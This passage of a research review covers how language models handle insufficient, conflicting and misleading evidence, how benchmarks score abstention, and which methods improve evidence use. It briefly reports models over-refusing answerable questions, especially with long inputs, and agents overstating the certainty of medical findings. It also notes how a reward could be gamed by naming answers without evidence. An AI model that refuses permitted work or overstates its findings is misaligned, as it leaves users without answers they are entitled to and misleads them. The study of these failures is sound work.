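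| Relevant region | 66.7% |
| Correct label for each comment | 81.4% |
| Relevant region and correct labels | 98.6% |

With both kinds of help, the model had to do little more than count or compare the labels, and it almost always succeeded. Similarly, the largest gains in DocScope came from facts that annotators had already extracted.

The labels helped more than the region did. Pointing out the region added only 3.6 points when the model had to judge the comments itself, but 17.2 points when it already had the labels. A model given only one of the two can still fail, either by misreading the replies or by counting replies to the wrong comment. The separate gains therefore understate how much each step contributes.

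Pointing out the region helped other models more. Across all 18 models and the full benchmark, it raised average accuracy from 43.9% to 55.0%. This gain may be larger partly because the comparison started from a prompt without explicit step-by-step reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also examined 50 questions that Claude Opus 4.7 got wrong even though it had the relevant region. In 60% of them, it misapplied the question's criterion, often too broadly or too narrowly. The rest involved the structure of the discussion (16%), the counting rule (14%) and misleading surface cues (10%).

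When the model had to list the comments, label each one and then combine the labels in separate steps, its accuracy rose to 70.0%, still far below 98.6%. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have come from choosing or labelling the comments.

Some of those labels may be debatable. Five people who read the complete discussions averaged 72.4% on a sample of 150 questions, well below the model's score with both kinds of help. The labels follow the question writer's criterion, which another careful reader might apply differently. The same problem arose on HERB, where the answer key depended on rules for who counted as a contributor. Giving models and people the full rule would help separate mistakes in applying it from disagreements about what it is.

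## What do models do when documents disagree or do not settle the question?

Almost every question so far has had one correct answer that the right documents support. Changes to the invented Orsa Tunnel collection can create harder cases. If the dairy's statement of why it switched to trains is removed, the remaining documents are relevant but not sufficient to answer the question. If a second council page dates the closure to 5 March instead of 3 March, the documents contradict each other, and the model has to work out which date is right or report the disagreement. If one engineer found cracks after a week with scanning equipment and another found none after an hour with a torch, the model has to decide how much weight to give each report.

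Models often guess when information is missing, although some recent ones refuse to answer too often. When sources disagree, models tend to present only one side. They also tend to state medical findings more firmly than the studies justify.

### When something is missing

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. A passage that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

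A rater can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer, so a context can be sufficient even if it is false. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, then asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to do the same. Given one worked example, Gemini matched 93% of their labels. Labelling a context sufficient whenever it contained the correct answer matched 81%.

They then sorted several models' answers by these labels. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

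| Model | Sufficient context (63 questions) | Insufficient context (52 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

These models date from 2024, and a single question changes a score by about two points. Still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave most of their wrong answers when the context was insufficient, so their errors were more often failures to abstain than failures to use evidence.

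Making a model abstain whenever the context is insufficient removes correct answers as well as wrong ones. The model may know the missing fact, guess a yes-or-no question correctly, or need the passage only to fill one gap. On MuSiQue, the context was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions, and Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 49.5% of those correctly. Forced abstention would have removed about 27 of the roughly 65 correct answers it gave per 100 questions.

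*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 newer and older models on altered versions of questions that leading models could answer. The changes were made to the question or the passages, for example by removing a needed fact or adding a contradictory one. Minor changes left the question answerable, while after larger ones the model should refuse. On questions with one document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused correctly 73.0% of the time. On questions with several documents, its rate was 36.1%, and the highest rate was 47.4%, by DeepSeek-R1.

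A refusal counted toward these scores only if the model also chose the right reason from six categories, such as missing information, contradiction or a false premise, so a model could refuse a question correctly and still be marked wrong. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it picked the right category only 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. The single-document and multi-document questions came from different datasets, so the number of documents may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

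Some recent models refuse to answer much more often when the input is long. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) used questions with a false premise, where the best response is to correct the premise. Claude Haiku refused none of them with 2,000 tokens of context and 89.6% with 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 78.8% at 512,000 tokens. Gemini Flash rose from 0.4% at 2,000 tokens to 35.0% at 256,000, then fell to 25.0% at 512,000. The extra length made the models less helpful but no more likely to accept the false premise. These questions do not test whether the models would refuse as often when a document simply lacks a fact.

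### When a false passage looks complete

By Joren and colleagues' definition, a passage that supports a wrong answer is sufficient, so a model that checks only for missing information has no reason to abstain. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this with three small models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and each context had five passages:

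- **Supportive:** all five came from the annotated evidence, with repeats where necessary.
- **Mixed:** three came from the annotated evidence and two were distractors.
- **Missing:** all five were distractors.
- **Misleading:** one evidence passage had its answer replaced with a false one, and the other four were distractors.

In one misleading passage, for instance, Jaime Jarrín's name replaced Ram Nath Kovind's as the president of India who took office in July 2017. No other passage gave the true answer, so the models never had to choose between a true passage and a false one.

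When told to abstain if the context lacked the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions in the missing condition. In the misleading condition, they answered 41.6% on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%.

Setiawan concludes that instructions to abstain make a model check whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is true. The results support this, but the test is hard. The models had instructions to use only the provided context, and without documents they could answer just 12% of these questions. For most questions, then, they had nothing to compare the false passage with, and a careful person who didn't already know the answer would often be misled too.

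Making the models abstain when their confident answer from memory differed from the one in the context cut the answer rate on misleading questions to 13.3%. But it also cut the answer rate with supportive passages from 79.3% to 33.4%, because the remembered answer was often wrong.

Models answered far fewer questions with misleading context from HotpotQA (20% on average, with the instruction to abstain) than from Natural Questions (63%). Setiawan suggests that a false name is easier to notice in a multi-hop question because it breaks the chain of facts. A simpler explanation may be that the models abstained because half the evidence was missing. HotpotQA questions need two passages, and the misleading context included only an altered version of one.

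With the instruction to abstain, the models declined 8.7% of the mixed-context questions that they had answered correctly with supportive passages. Most of those abstentions were probably unnecessary, because when Setiawan checked 200 of the mixed contexts by hand, 88% were clearly sufficient, 8% were borderline and only 4% were insufficient. A separate check of 200 altered passages found that 13% were clearly broken, such as one that had replaced the Dutch Empire with a brewery. Leaving those out barely changed the results.

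### When sources contradict each other

How a model should respond when documents disagree depends on why they disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) contains 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each. Two annotators independently decided whether and why the results differed, then settled their disagreements, and a third reviewed the labels. The paper also specifies how a good answer should treat each type of difference.

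The last two columns show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning, answered in the expected way.

| Type | Questions | Expected answer | Ordinary prompt | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer plainly | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Describe the different views neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |
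| Outdated or false information | 67 | Use the up-to-date or reliable source | 74.2% | 80.3% |

The model did worst on conflicting opinions and research findings, such as whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. Cattan and colleagues examined its failures and found answers that gave only one view or strongly favoured one. When there was no conflict, or the conflict came from outdated information, the model made the opposite mistake of hedging or listing several answers when one was clearly right.

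An answer can include the correct fact and still handle a conflict between sources badly. One question asks when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out. Most sources gave 4 April 2017, but one gave 30 May, the date of the last episode. A sample answer that failed gave 4 April as the date the season premiered and 30 May as the date it "was released". Across the questions with one correct answer, Gemini included that answer 90.8% of the time.

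Telling the model the type of conflict raised its score on conflicting views by more than 50 points. The model could therefore write a balanced answer, but had difficulty recognising when a question called for one. When it had to predict the type of conflict itself before answering, it reached 73.3%. The original score may also have been low partly because the prompt didn't tell the model to describe disagreements.

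The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so the table doesn't show how common conflicts are in ordinary searches. False information was rare, with only five cases. Search engines may filter out much of it, so Setiawan's altered passages test a less common problem.

### When studies differ in quality

Researchers can use systematic reviews in medicine to test whether models can weigh studies. In these reviews, experts gather the studies on a question, judge their quality and combine their results. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces such reviews, also rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low.

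*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, giving them the studies behind each conclusion. The models had to say how a treatment compared with an alternative on some outcome, choosing from "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%.

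All the models did badly when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", and they often confused it with "no difference". One question was about daily testing compared with ten days of isolation for pupils who had been in contact with someone infected with the coronavirus. The reviewers considered the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. None of the 24 models got this question right. DeepSeek V3, for example, had the full paper but answered "no difference" without mentioning either problem. It also relied on symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

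They all missed another question about whether the drug methylphenidate reduces fatigue. In the only study supplied, fatigue fell significantly among patients on the drug but not significantly among those on a placebo. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug worked better, but the reviewers found no difference. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

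Accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence and with the share of studies that agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 scored 92.5% when all of them agreed and 41.2% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models aren't sceptical enough of weak studies. But the comparison by agreement is partly circular, because they counted a study as agreeing only if DeepSeek V3 gave the review's answer when it read that study alone. The measure therefore also reflects how well the model reads a single study.

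The models also had less evidence than the reviewers, because the researchers could supply the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles. For the rest they used abstracts, which may leave out flaws in a study's design. But asking the models to grade each study before answering didn't remove the link between accuracy and certainty, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

Two follow-ups from 2026 had agents find the studies themselves. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' written conclusions with those of 268 recent Cochrane reviews. The researchers split each conclusion into single facts and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's facts that the review supported with the share of the review's facts that the agent covered. The best of the eight systems in the main test, o3-deep-research,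 scored 0.508 when it could find the review online and 0.337 when the researchers blocked the reviews. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 with the reviews blocked.

Much of the weakness seems to come from how the models use evidence. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs and found synthesis errors in 18, such as overstating very uncertain findings or inventing effect sizes, and errors in retrieving or selecting sources in six. Searching also added little when the models had no access to the reviews. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 with no tools and 0.300 with restricted tools, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 and 0.297.

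*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four open-weight agents on 65 questions from even newer reviews. Agents that read the relevant review failed 2.3% of the time, and all of those failures came from penalties for bad citations, not from wrong conclusions. Agents that never retrieved the review failed 29.8% of the time. Whether an agent read the review depended on its own actions, so harder questions may explain some of this difference. But a model with a finished review doesn't have to weigh the evidence itself, much as models given written-out facts in DocScope didn't have to read them from the documents.

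Even with the review available, the agents' wording didn't match its certainty in 19% to 33% of attempts, depending on the agent. The wording was too strong in 78% of those answers. A typical mistake was to write that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence was of low certainty and the answer should have said "may make little or no difference". Nearly all of these answers stated an acceptable certainty rating elsewhere, so the agents had usually identified the uncertainty but left it out of the main claim.

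When Gumus hid the reviews, average scores fell from 0.839–0.895 to 0.320–0.570. In 43 of 160 attempts, the agent submitted no answer, usually because it was still searching when it reached its message limit. Among 17 failed answers that an AI assistant examined, ten gave a lower certainty than the review and two overstated the findings. The lower certainty may be reasonable, since an agent that has found only some of the trials has less reason for confidence than reviewers who had them all.

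### How scoring changes the result

The usual grading rewards guessing, since a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $c$ points and an abstention still scores zero. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is positive only if $p > c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points, it should be more than 75% sure.

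The penalty for wrong answers can change which model looks best. On Joren and colleagues' 115 labelled questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 58 right answers and 30 wrong ones, while Gemini 1.5 Flash gave 53 right and 21 wrong. Pro is more accurate, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, Flash leads by 32 points to 28. Flash scores higher whenever the penalty is more than about 0.56 points. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film date.

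Setiawan uses the opposite scoring, counting any answer to a misleading context as a failure, even a correct one. This hardly affects the totals, because so few of those answers were correct, but it would penalise a stronger model that detected the false passage and answered correctly from memory. WebDetective values abstention in another way, by scoring whether models decline at the right times.

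Benchmarks also differ on what a model should do with a contradiction, so the same answer could pass one test and fail another. Suppose one passage gives a company's revenue as $10 million and another as $12 million. Joren and colleagues would class the context as insufficient and want the model to abstain. Muhamed and colleagues would want it to refuse and identify the contradiction. If one figure were out of date, Cattan and colleagues would want the newer one.

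Polzak and colleagues accept only an exact match with one of their five labels, which can hide a partly correct answer. One question asked whether surgical drains affect the formation of lymphocysts, pockets of fluid that can develop after an operation. DeepSeek V3 reported that one study suggested a lower rate on an indirect measure and the other found no significant difference, then answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had combined the studies and found no significant difference, so the model's answer was marked wrong. A grader who read the full explanation might have given it some credit. Polzak and colleagues also label "may reduce" as "lower", so a model that answers "uncertain effect" because the evidence is weak can be marked wrong.

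Grading longer answers takes more judgement. In Jung and colleagues' study, two doctors decided whether the review supported each of an agent's facts, contradicted it or did neither. They agreed on only 69% of these facts, and 83% of the time on whether an agent had covered a fact from the review. In Gumus's study, two language-model judges differed mainly over the penalty for citing irrelevant sources. On one set of answers, the first applied it to 1% and the second to 43%, which changed some of the rankings. Both judges gave similar results for wording that didn't match the certainty of the evidence, so that finding is more secure. But Gumus wrote the scoring rules alone, and doctors had not yet graded any of the answers.

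These disagreements are between a model's answer and a published review. Experts may also disagree about what the studies show, but none of the three medical tests compares the models with a second team of reviewers working from the same studies. That comparison would help separate models' errors from differences that also occur between experts, and show how often each happens.

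## What helps a model combine the evidence it has?

Most tested remedies raise accuracy by getting more of the needed evidence to the model. Few experiments show a gain when the model already had that evidence. In the clearest exceptions, the model can divide a long text into pieces and combine the results with code.

An improved system may have better access to evidence or make better use of it. To tell these apart, a researcher can give the original and improved systems the same evidence, or look separately at the questions for which the original system already had all the evidence it needed.

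### Delivering more complete evidence

In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built QEMem for assistants that answer questions about past conversations. It uses several queries to search stored summaries, extracted facts and original messages. It then writes cards that each state a claim, its role in the answer and its source, and searches again if something seems missing.

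On 1,540 questions about ten long conversations, QEMem with Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for NEMORI, an earlier system that used the same stored memory. QEMem retrieved all the annotated evidence for 93.5% of the questions, compared with 68.8% for NEMORI.

*TESSERA* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2026) repairs a similar loss on web pages. Turning a page into chunks of plain text can drop table cells or separate them from their headings. When asked who produced *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory*, a model answered with the director, Mel Stuart, because the extracted text had a blank where the producers' names should have been. The method reopens the retrieved pages and picks out relevant rows, list items and paragraphs. It labels each with the page title, section and column headings, then replaces the third chunk with them, without lengthening the prompt. On 7,851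 questions, this raised accuracy by 5.0 to 6.2 points, depending on the search system.

Both teams also grouped questions by what the original system had retrieved:

| System | What the original system had | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEMem | All the evidence | 1,054 | 90.4% | 92.5% |
| QEMem | Part of it | 182 | 59.9% | 81.9% |
| QEMem | None of it | 295 | 36.6% | 84.1% |
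| Tessera | The evidence, in the model's input | 4,240 | 90.7% | 91.9% |
| Tessera | The evidence, in a stored chunk the model didn't receive | 832 | 54.0% | 70.9% |
| Tessera | Evidence damaged by extraction or cutting | 390 | 60.8% | 82.3% |
| Tessera | The right page not among those reopened | 421 | 39.9% | 43.7% |

QEMem's gains are small where NEMORI already had all the evidence, partly because NEMORI made few errors there. But QEMem also removed a smaller share of those errors, about 22%, compared with 75% when NEMORI had none of the evidence.

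Even the 2.1-point gain in the first row may come partly from access to evidence. Li and colleagues counted evidence as retrieved if NEMORI found a summary of the conversation the evidence came from. That summary could have left out a needed detail, and the model's prompt included the original messages with all the evidence for only 16.2% of questions.

QEMem's cards are the part most directly intended to help a model relate facts to each other, but they barely changed accuracy. With Haiku, an ordinary search that filled the prompt with as much text as QEMem scored 83.7%. Using QEMem's own search instead raised this to 88.4%, adding the cards raised it to 89.1%, and adding follow-up searches raised it to 89.6%. With Claude Opus 4.5, the cards lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The cards also make sources easier to check, which may be reason enough to keep them.

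Hua and colleagues ran a more controlled test on 715 questions for which one stored chunk contained all the evidence but the model hadn't received that chunk. Giving the model the chunk, in third position, raised accuracy from 49.1% to 78.5%. Tessera, which had to find the evidence itself, reached 65.0%.

To check whether the model did better simply because it saw more of the right page, the researchers put a different chunk of similar length from the same page in the third position. Such a chunk existed for 667 questions. Of these, the model answered 339 correctly with its original chunks, 353 with the other chunk and 522 with the evidence chunk, so almost all the gain came from the particular passage.

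The remaining gap also comes mostly from access. Supplying the evidence chunk produced 96 more correct answers than Tessera did. For 61 of these, Tessera hadn't reopened the page containing the evidence, and for the other 35 it had reopened the page but didn't select the evidence.

Headings blur the distinction between access to evidence and use of it. Rows and paragraphs raised accuracy by 4.6 points when Tessera added their titles and headings, but by only 1.8 points without them. The difference is better counted as access, like the gains from the parsed corpus in OfficeQA Pro, because a number has no clear meaning without its column heading.

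Because one chunk was enough to answer each of the 715 questions, the test provides little evidence about combining passages. Hua and colleagues also put Tessera inside a search agent. On FRAMES, whose questions need 2 to 15 pages each, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 64.4%, with gains of 9.3 points on questions that require reasoning about tables and 7.8 points on numerical ones. On MuSiQue, whose questions come from ordinary paragraphs, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. If Tessera mainly helped the agent combine facts, accuracy on MuSiQue should have risen more.

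### Organising documents as graphs or tables

A graph could help a model follow connections between distant passages. Fu (2026) tested this in *Beyond Linear Context*, using a model with 9 billion parameters and 234 multiple-choice questions about 30 detective novels. The model answered 126 questions correctly (53.85%) with the best of five graph methods, 121 (51.71%) with ordinary vector retrieval, and 94 (40.17%) without the novel.

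A difference of five questions could easily be due to chance. None of the 15 comparisons between graph methods and the alternatives was statistically significant after Fu corrected for the number of comparisons. The best graph method may also have an unfair advantage, because Fu selected it while examining the same novels.

Many of the graphs didn't contain the clues, so no method of moving through those graphs could have found them. Two programs had built the graphs, and one set contained 16% of the annotated clue positions while the other contained 73%.

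Better graphs might not have helped this model much, though. Fu supplied every official clue paragraph in a version designed to limit the effect of the options' order, and the model's accuracy was 47% to 62%, depending on which option was correct. That range includes the 53.85% from the best graph method, so the model also seems to have had trouble using the clues.

In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) let the model choose a structure to suit each question. Their system, R3Con, first summarises what each document contributes to the question. It then reads each document again alongside the summaries of the others, designs a table or other structure, fills it in from the documents, and writes code to work out the answer.

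One example is the question of how many people Dracula killed in Bram Stoker's novel. A newspaper cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm. The ship's log ends with the captain's plan to tie himself to the wheel. A model can identify the corpse as the captain only by reading the two together. R3Con found all 13 victims, and the nine other methods missed some.

On CorpusQA, where a question can require hundreds of documents, R3Con scored 70.6%. The next best method, which also chose a structure for each question, scored 50.8%, and two graph-based retrieval methods scored 9.4% and 10.9%. All the methods used the same model and started from the same documents, but the documents were too long to fit in the context, so each method determined what the model received. A method that retrieves only a few passages will do badly on such questions, however well its model combines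 them.

Removing the summaries lowered R3Con's score by 18.1 points, and removing the structure lowered it by 7.4. The second reading, which solved the Dracula example, seems to matter less. Theologitis and colleagues report that using fewer rounds of reading lowers accuracy only slightly, and in the first round the model reads each document without summaries of the others. So most of the benefit on these benchmarks probably comes from condensing each document with the question in mind.

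A stronger model made this elaborate procedure much less necessary. Claude Code, an agent given the documents in a folder, scored about 70% with Claude Sonnet 5. R3Con's main advantage was its lower cost, $439 for the whole test compared with $1,625 for Claude Code.

### Reading in pieces with code

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) provides the best evidence that a model can make better use of the text it has. In a recursive language model, the long text is stored as a variable in a Python program, outside the model's context. The model is given the text's length and a short sample, then writes code to inspect parts of the text, split it up and call a language model on the pieces. The code stores the results, and only short extracts return to the main model's context.

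To find how many of a council's 20 notices closed a road to lorries, the program could send each notice to a fresh model call, ask whether it did, and count the positive answers. Each call handles one short notice, and the main model never has to hold all 20 in its context.

Two of the tests used texts short enough to fit in GPT-5's context window, so the ordinary model and the recursive version had the same evidence. The first, a 131,000-token version of Oolong, requires the model to classify its items. The second, OOLONG-Pairs, requires the model to find every pair of items that meets some condition.

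| GPT-5 set-up | Oolong | OOLONG-Pairs (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the context | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, no further model calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code that can call a model on the pieces | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, with up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On Oolong, code alone didn't help, probably because a program can't classify text by its meaning without calling a model. Adding model calls raised the score by 20 points, to 12 points above the ordinary model's. But with only 50 tasks, each score has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, but the rise from 0.1 to 58.0 is far too large to be due to chance.

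Part of that rise may come from how the answer is written. GPT-5 on its own has to write out a long list of pairs, while a program can generate the list from the labels. This is still an improvement in use, but the original model may have failed at producing the list more than at relating the facts. (The smaller calls in these tests went to GPT-5-mini, so a stronger model wasn't the reason for the gains.)

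Zhang and colleagues also tested BrowseComp-Plus with 1,000 documents per question, far more text than GPT-5 can take in. The recursive version scored 91.3%, compared with 70.5% for an agent that repeatedly summarised what it read. A general coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94.0%. The methods differed in what text reached the model, so the scores reflect both which evidence it received and how well it used that evidence.

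Results from other teams are mixed. Wang (2026) tested recursion on shorter Oolong texts in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, with 20 questions per condition. Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6% to 60.0% with recursion, and to 55.0% with a second level of calls. DeepSeek v3.2's score rose from 0% to 42.1%, but this is weak evidence that recursion helped it combine evidence. It had scored 0% because it found the answers but wrote long explanations when the scorer expected a fixed format. Some of Kimi K2's losses were also formatting errors, such as returning a line of code that would print the answer.

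Recursion can even make a model answer from memory instead of from the text. Wang asked DeepSeek for "magic numbers" hidden in a document. It found them every time without recursion, but with two levels of recursive calls it sometimes gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

In *Realize What Matters*, recursion scored only 27.4% on CorpusQA with a fairly small model. *Context Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of managing a 32,000-token context on BrowseComp-Plus and found that repeated summarising did better than recursion. How much recursion helps seems to depend on whether the model can write suitable code and whether the task requires judging nearly every item in the text.

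More capable set-ups give each piece of the input to a complete agent with its own files and tools. With GPT-5, the design in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) scored 81.36% on synthetic Oolong questions, compared with a published score of 71.75% for OpenAI's Codex agent using the same model. Some inputs reached 4 million tokens, so this gain also mixes better access to the evidence with better use of it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same design scored 89.77%.

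### Training models to find and use evidence

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 successful examples of recursive reading. Its scores on four unrelated long-text tasks rose by a median of 28.3% in relative terms, and it made fewer mistakes managing the code. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) found that agents trained to divide up their work did better than single agents at every length tested on Oolong's real texts.

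Training for search agents mostly rewards finding evidence. *SEEDS* (2026) gives an agent extra reward for opening the annotated supporting documents, including those that supply only a middle step. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) scores a set of documents $D$ by how likely they make the correct answer:

$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log \pi\big(y^*_\ell \mid x, D, y^*_{<\ell}\big).$$

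Here $x$ is the question, $y^*$ is the correct answer, $L$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\pi$ is the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives each token after seeing the earlier ones. Besides those tokens, the copy sees only the question and the documents. If it also saw the agent's reasoning, the agent could raise its score by mentioning possible answers without finding any evidence. A higher $\Phi$ means the documents are more useful to this model, so the reward encourages better searches.

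*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trains agents to judge whether their searches have found enough. The agents' queries became more varied and found more of the relevant documents, which improved their access to evidence.

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia used in many training studies has gaps in its coverage. Correcting them improved results more than switching between training algorithms did. Comparing two trained agents can therefore be misleading if they searched different collections.

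*Search-GRT* (2026) tries to separate gains in finding evidence from gains in using it. Its agents retrieved a document containing the answer more often than agents trained with an earlier method, Search-R1, and were more likely to answer correctly when they had retrieved one. The second result suggests that they used evidence better, but the two groups had different documents and found the answer on different questions. A document can also contain the right words without supporting the answer.

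A cleaner design gives the model the same text before and after training, so an improvement can't come from better searching. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) does this by training models with the whole text already in the context. From one of its data sources, it keeps only examples with two to five pieces of evidence and discards those where a single piece provides most of the benefit.

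### Tracking evidence and checking claims

EvidenceLoop, from *Demystifying Deep Search*, aims to stop agents losing track of facts they have already found. Three agents explore a question in parallel, for up to three rounds. The system stores every source under an identifier, and the summaries passed between rounds keep these identifiers so that an agent can reopen the full text. Before submitting an answer, an agent must split it into individual claims and link each one to a source. A separate checker decides whether the sources support the claims and whether the claims together support the answer. If either check fails, the checker explains the problem and the agent can continue.

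On WebDetective's 200 questions, EvidenceLoop raised DeepSeek-R1's utilization score from 15.55% to 23.79% and its share of correct answers from 20.0% to 25.0%. The share of questions for which the model had sufficient knowledge stayed at 61.5%, so the improvement seems to come from better use of the knowledge it had.

The published percentages imply that DeepSeek-R1 alone correctly answered 22 of the 123 questions for which it had sufficient knowledge, and EvidenceLoop answered 37. But EvidenceLoop attempted more questions, 188 compared with 160. Its correct answers rose from 40 to 50 and its wrong answers from 120 to 138, so the share of attempts that were right hardly changed (25% and 27%). These results are surprising for a system designed to decline when its evidence is incomplete. Some of the gain may come from answering questions that DeepSeek-R1 would have left unanswered.

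An increase of ten correct answers in 200 could be due to chance. EvidenceLoop also had more attempts at each question, and the paper doesn't compare it with running DeepSeek-R1 several times and choosing among the answers.

With a newer version of DeepSeek-R1, EvidenceLoop raised the utilization score from 16.36% to 25.00%. The share of questions with sufficient knowledge also rose, from 61% to 68%. There is little sign that the stored evidence or the checker was the main cause of the utilization gain, since the model still scored 24.38% without the stored evidence and 23.46% without the checker. Removing the stored evidence lowered the search score much more, from 71.5% to 63.0%. Like Reflexion's mixed results on iAgentBench, these results don't establish that reviewing an answer makes a model better at combining evidence.

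### Stopping when the evidence is enough

An agent can stop before it has all the evidence, or continue after it has the decisive passage, as Nemotron often did. Early stopping seems to be common. *DoGBench* (2026) cites SeekBench, a study in which trained search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

Several systems take this decision away from the agent. *Harness-Search* (2026) has a separate model draft an answer from the collected evidence. If the draft reveals a missing fact or an unsupported connection, the agent has to search again in a new direction. *HALT* (2026) lists the claims that a multi-hop answer requires and, by default, stops only when the retrieved sentences support all of them. For the question about the engineer's employer, it would need one sentence naming the engineer who inspected the tunnel and another naming that engineer's firm. The list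 can come from a model that has seen only the question or from the benchmark's annotations, which a real agent wouldn't have.

Checking each requirement separately can catch gaps that an overall judgement misses. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) gives an example in which the evidence lacks one of two required dates. Its method, Certify, was more accurate at deciding whether to answer than search agents and other sufficiency checks in their usual configurations. When Certify and a fast commercial model judged the same evidence, Certify only matched the model's accuracy, but it didn't need an extra model call.

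Enforcing a stopping rule in software is more reliable than explaining the rule to an agent. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents often searched again after judging their results useless. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B permission to answer without evidence, it stopped earlier whether or not its results were useful. When they stated a limit on searches, the smaller models tended to answer at the limit, whatever that limit was. Every model did worse when the researchers explained the stopping rule than when the software enforced it.

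Forcing an agent like Nemotron to stop searching could help it, while making an agent continue can improve its access to evidence if the next search finds what is missing. HALT leaves the search agent and the model that writes the answer unchanged, so stopping at the right moment won't fix the answer if that model misreads a passage or combines two facts wrongly.
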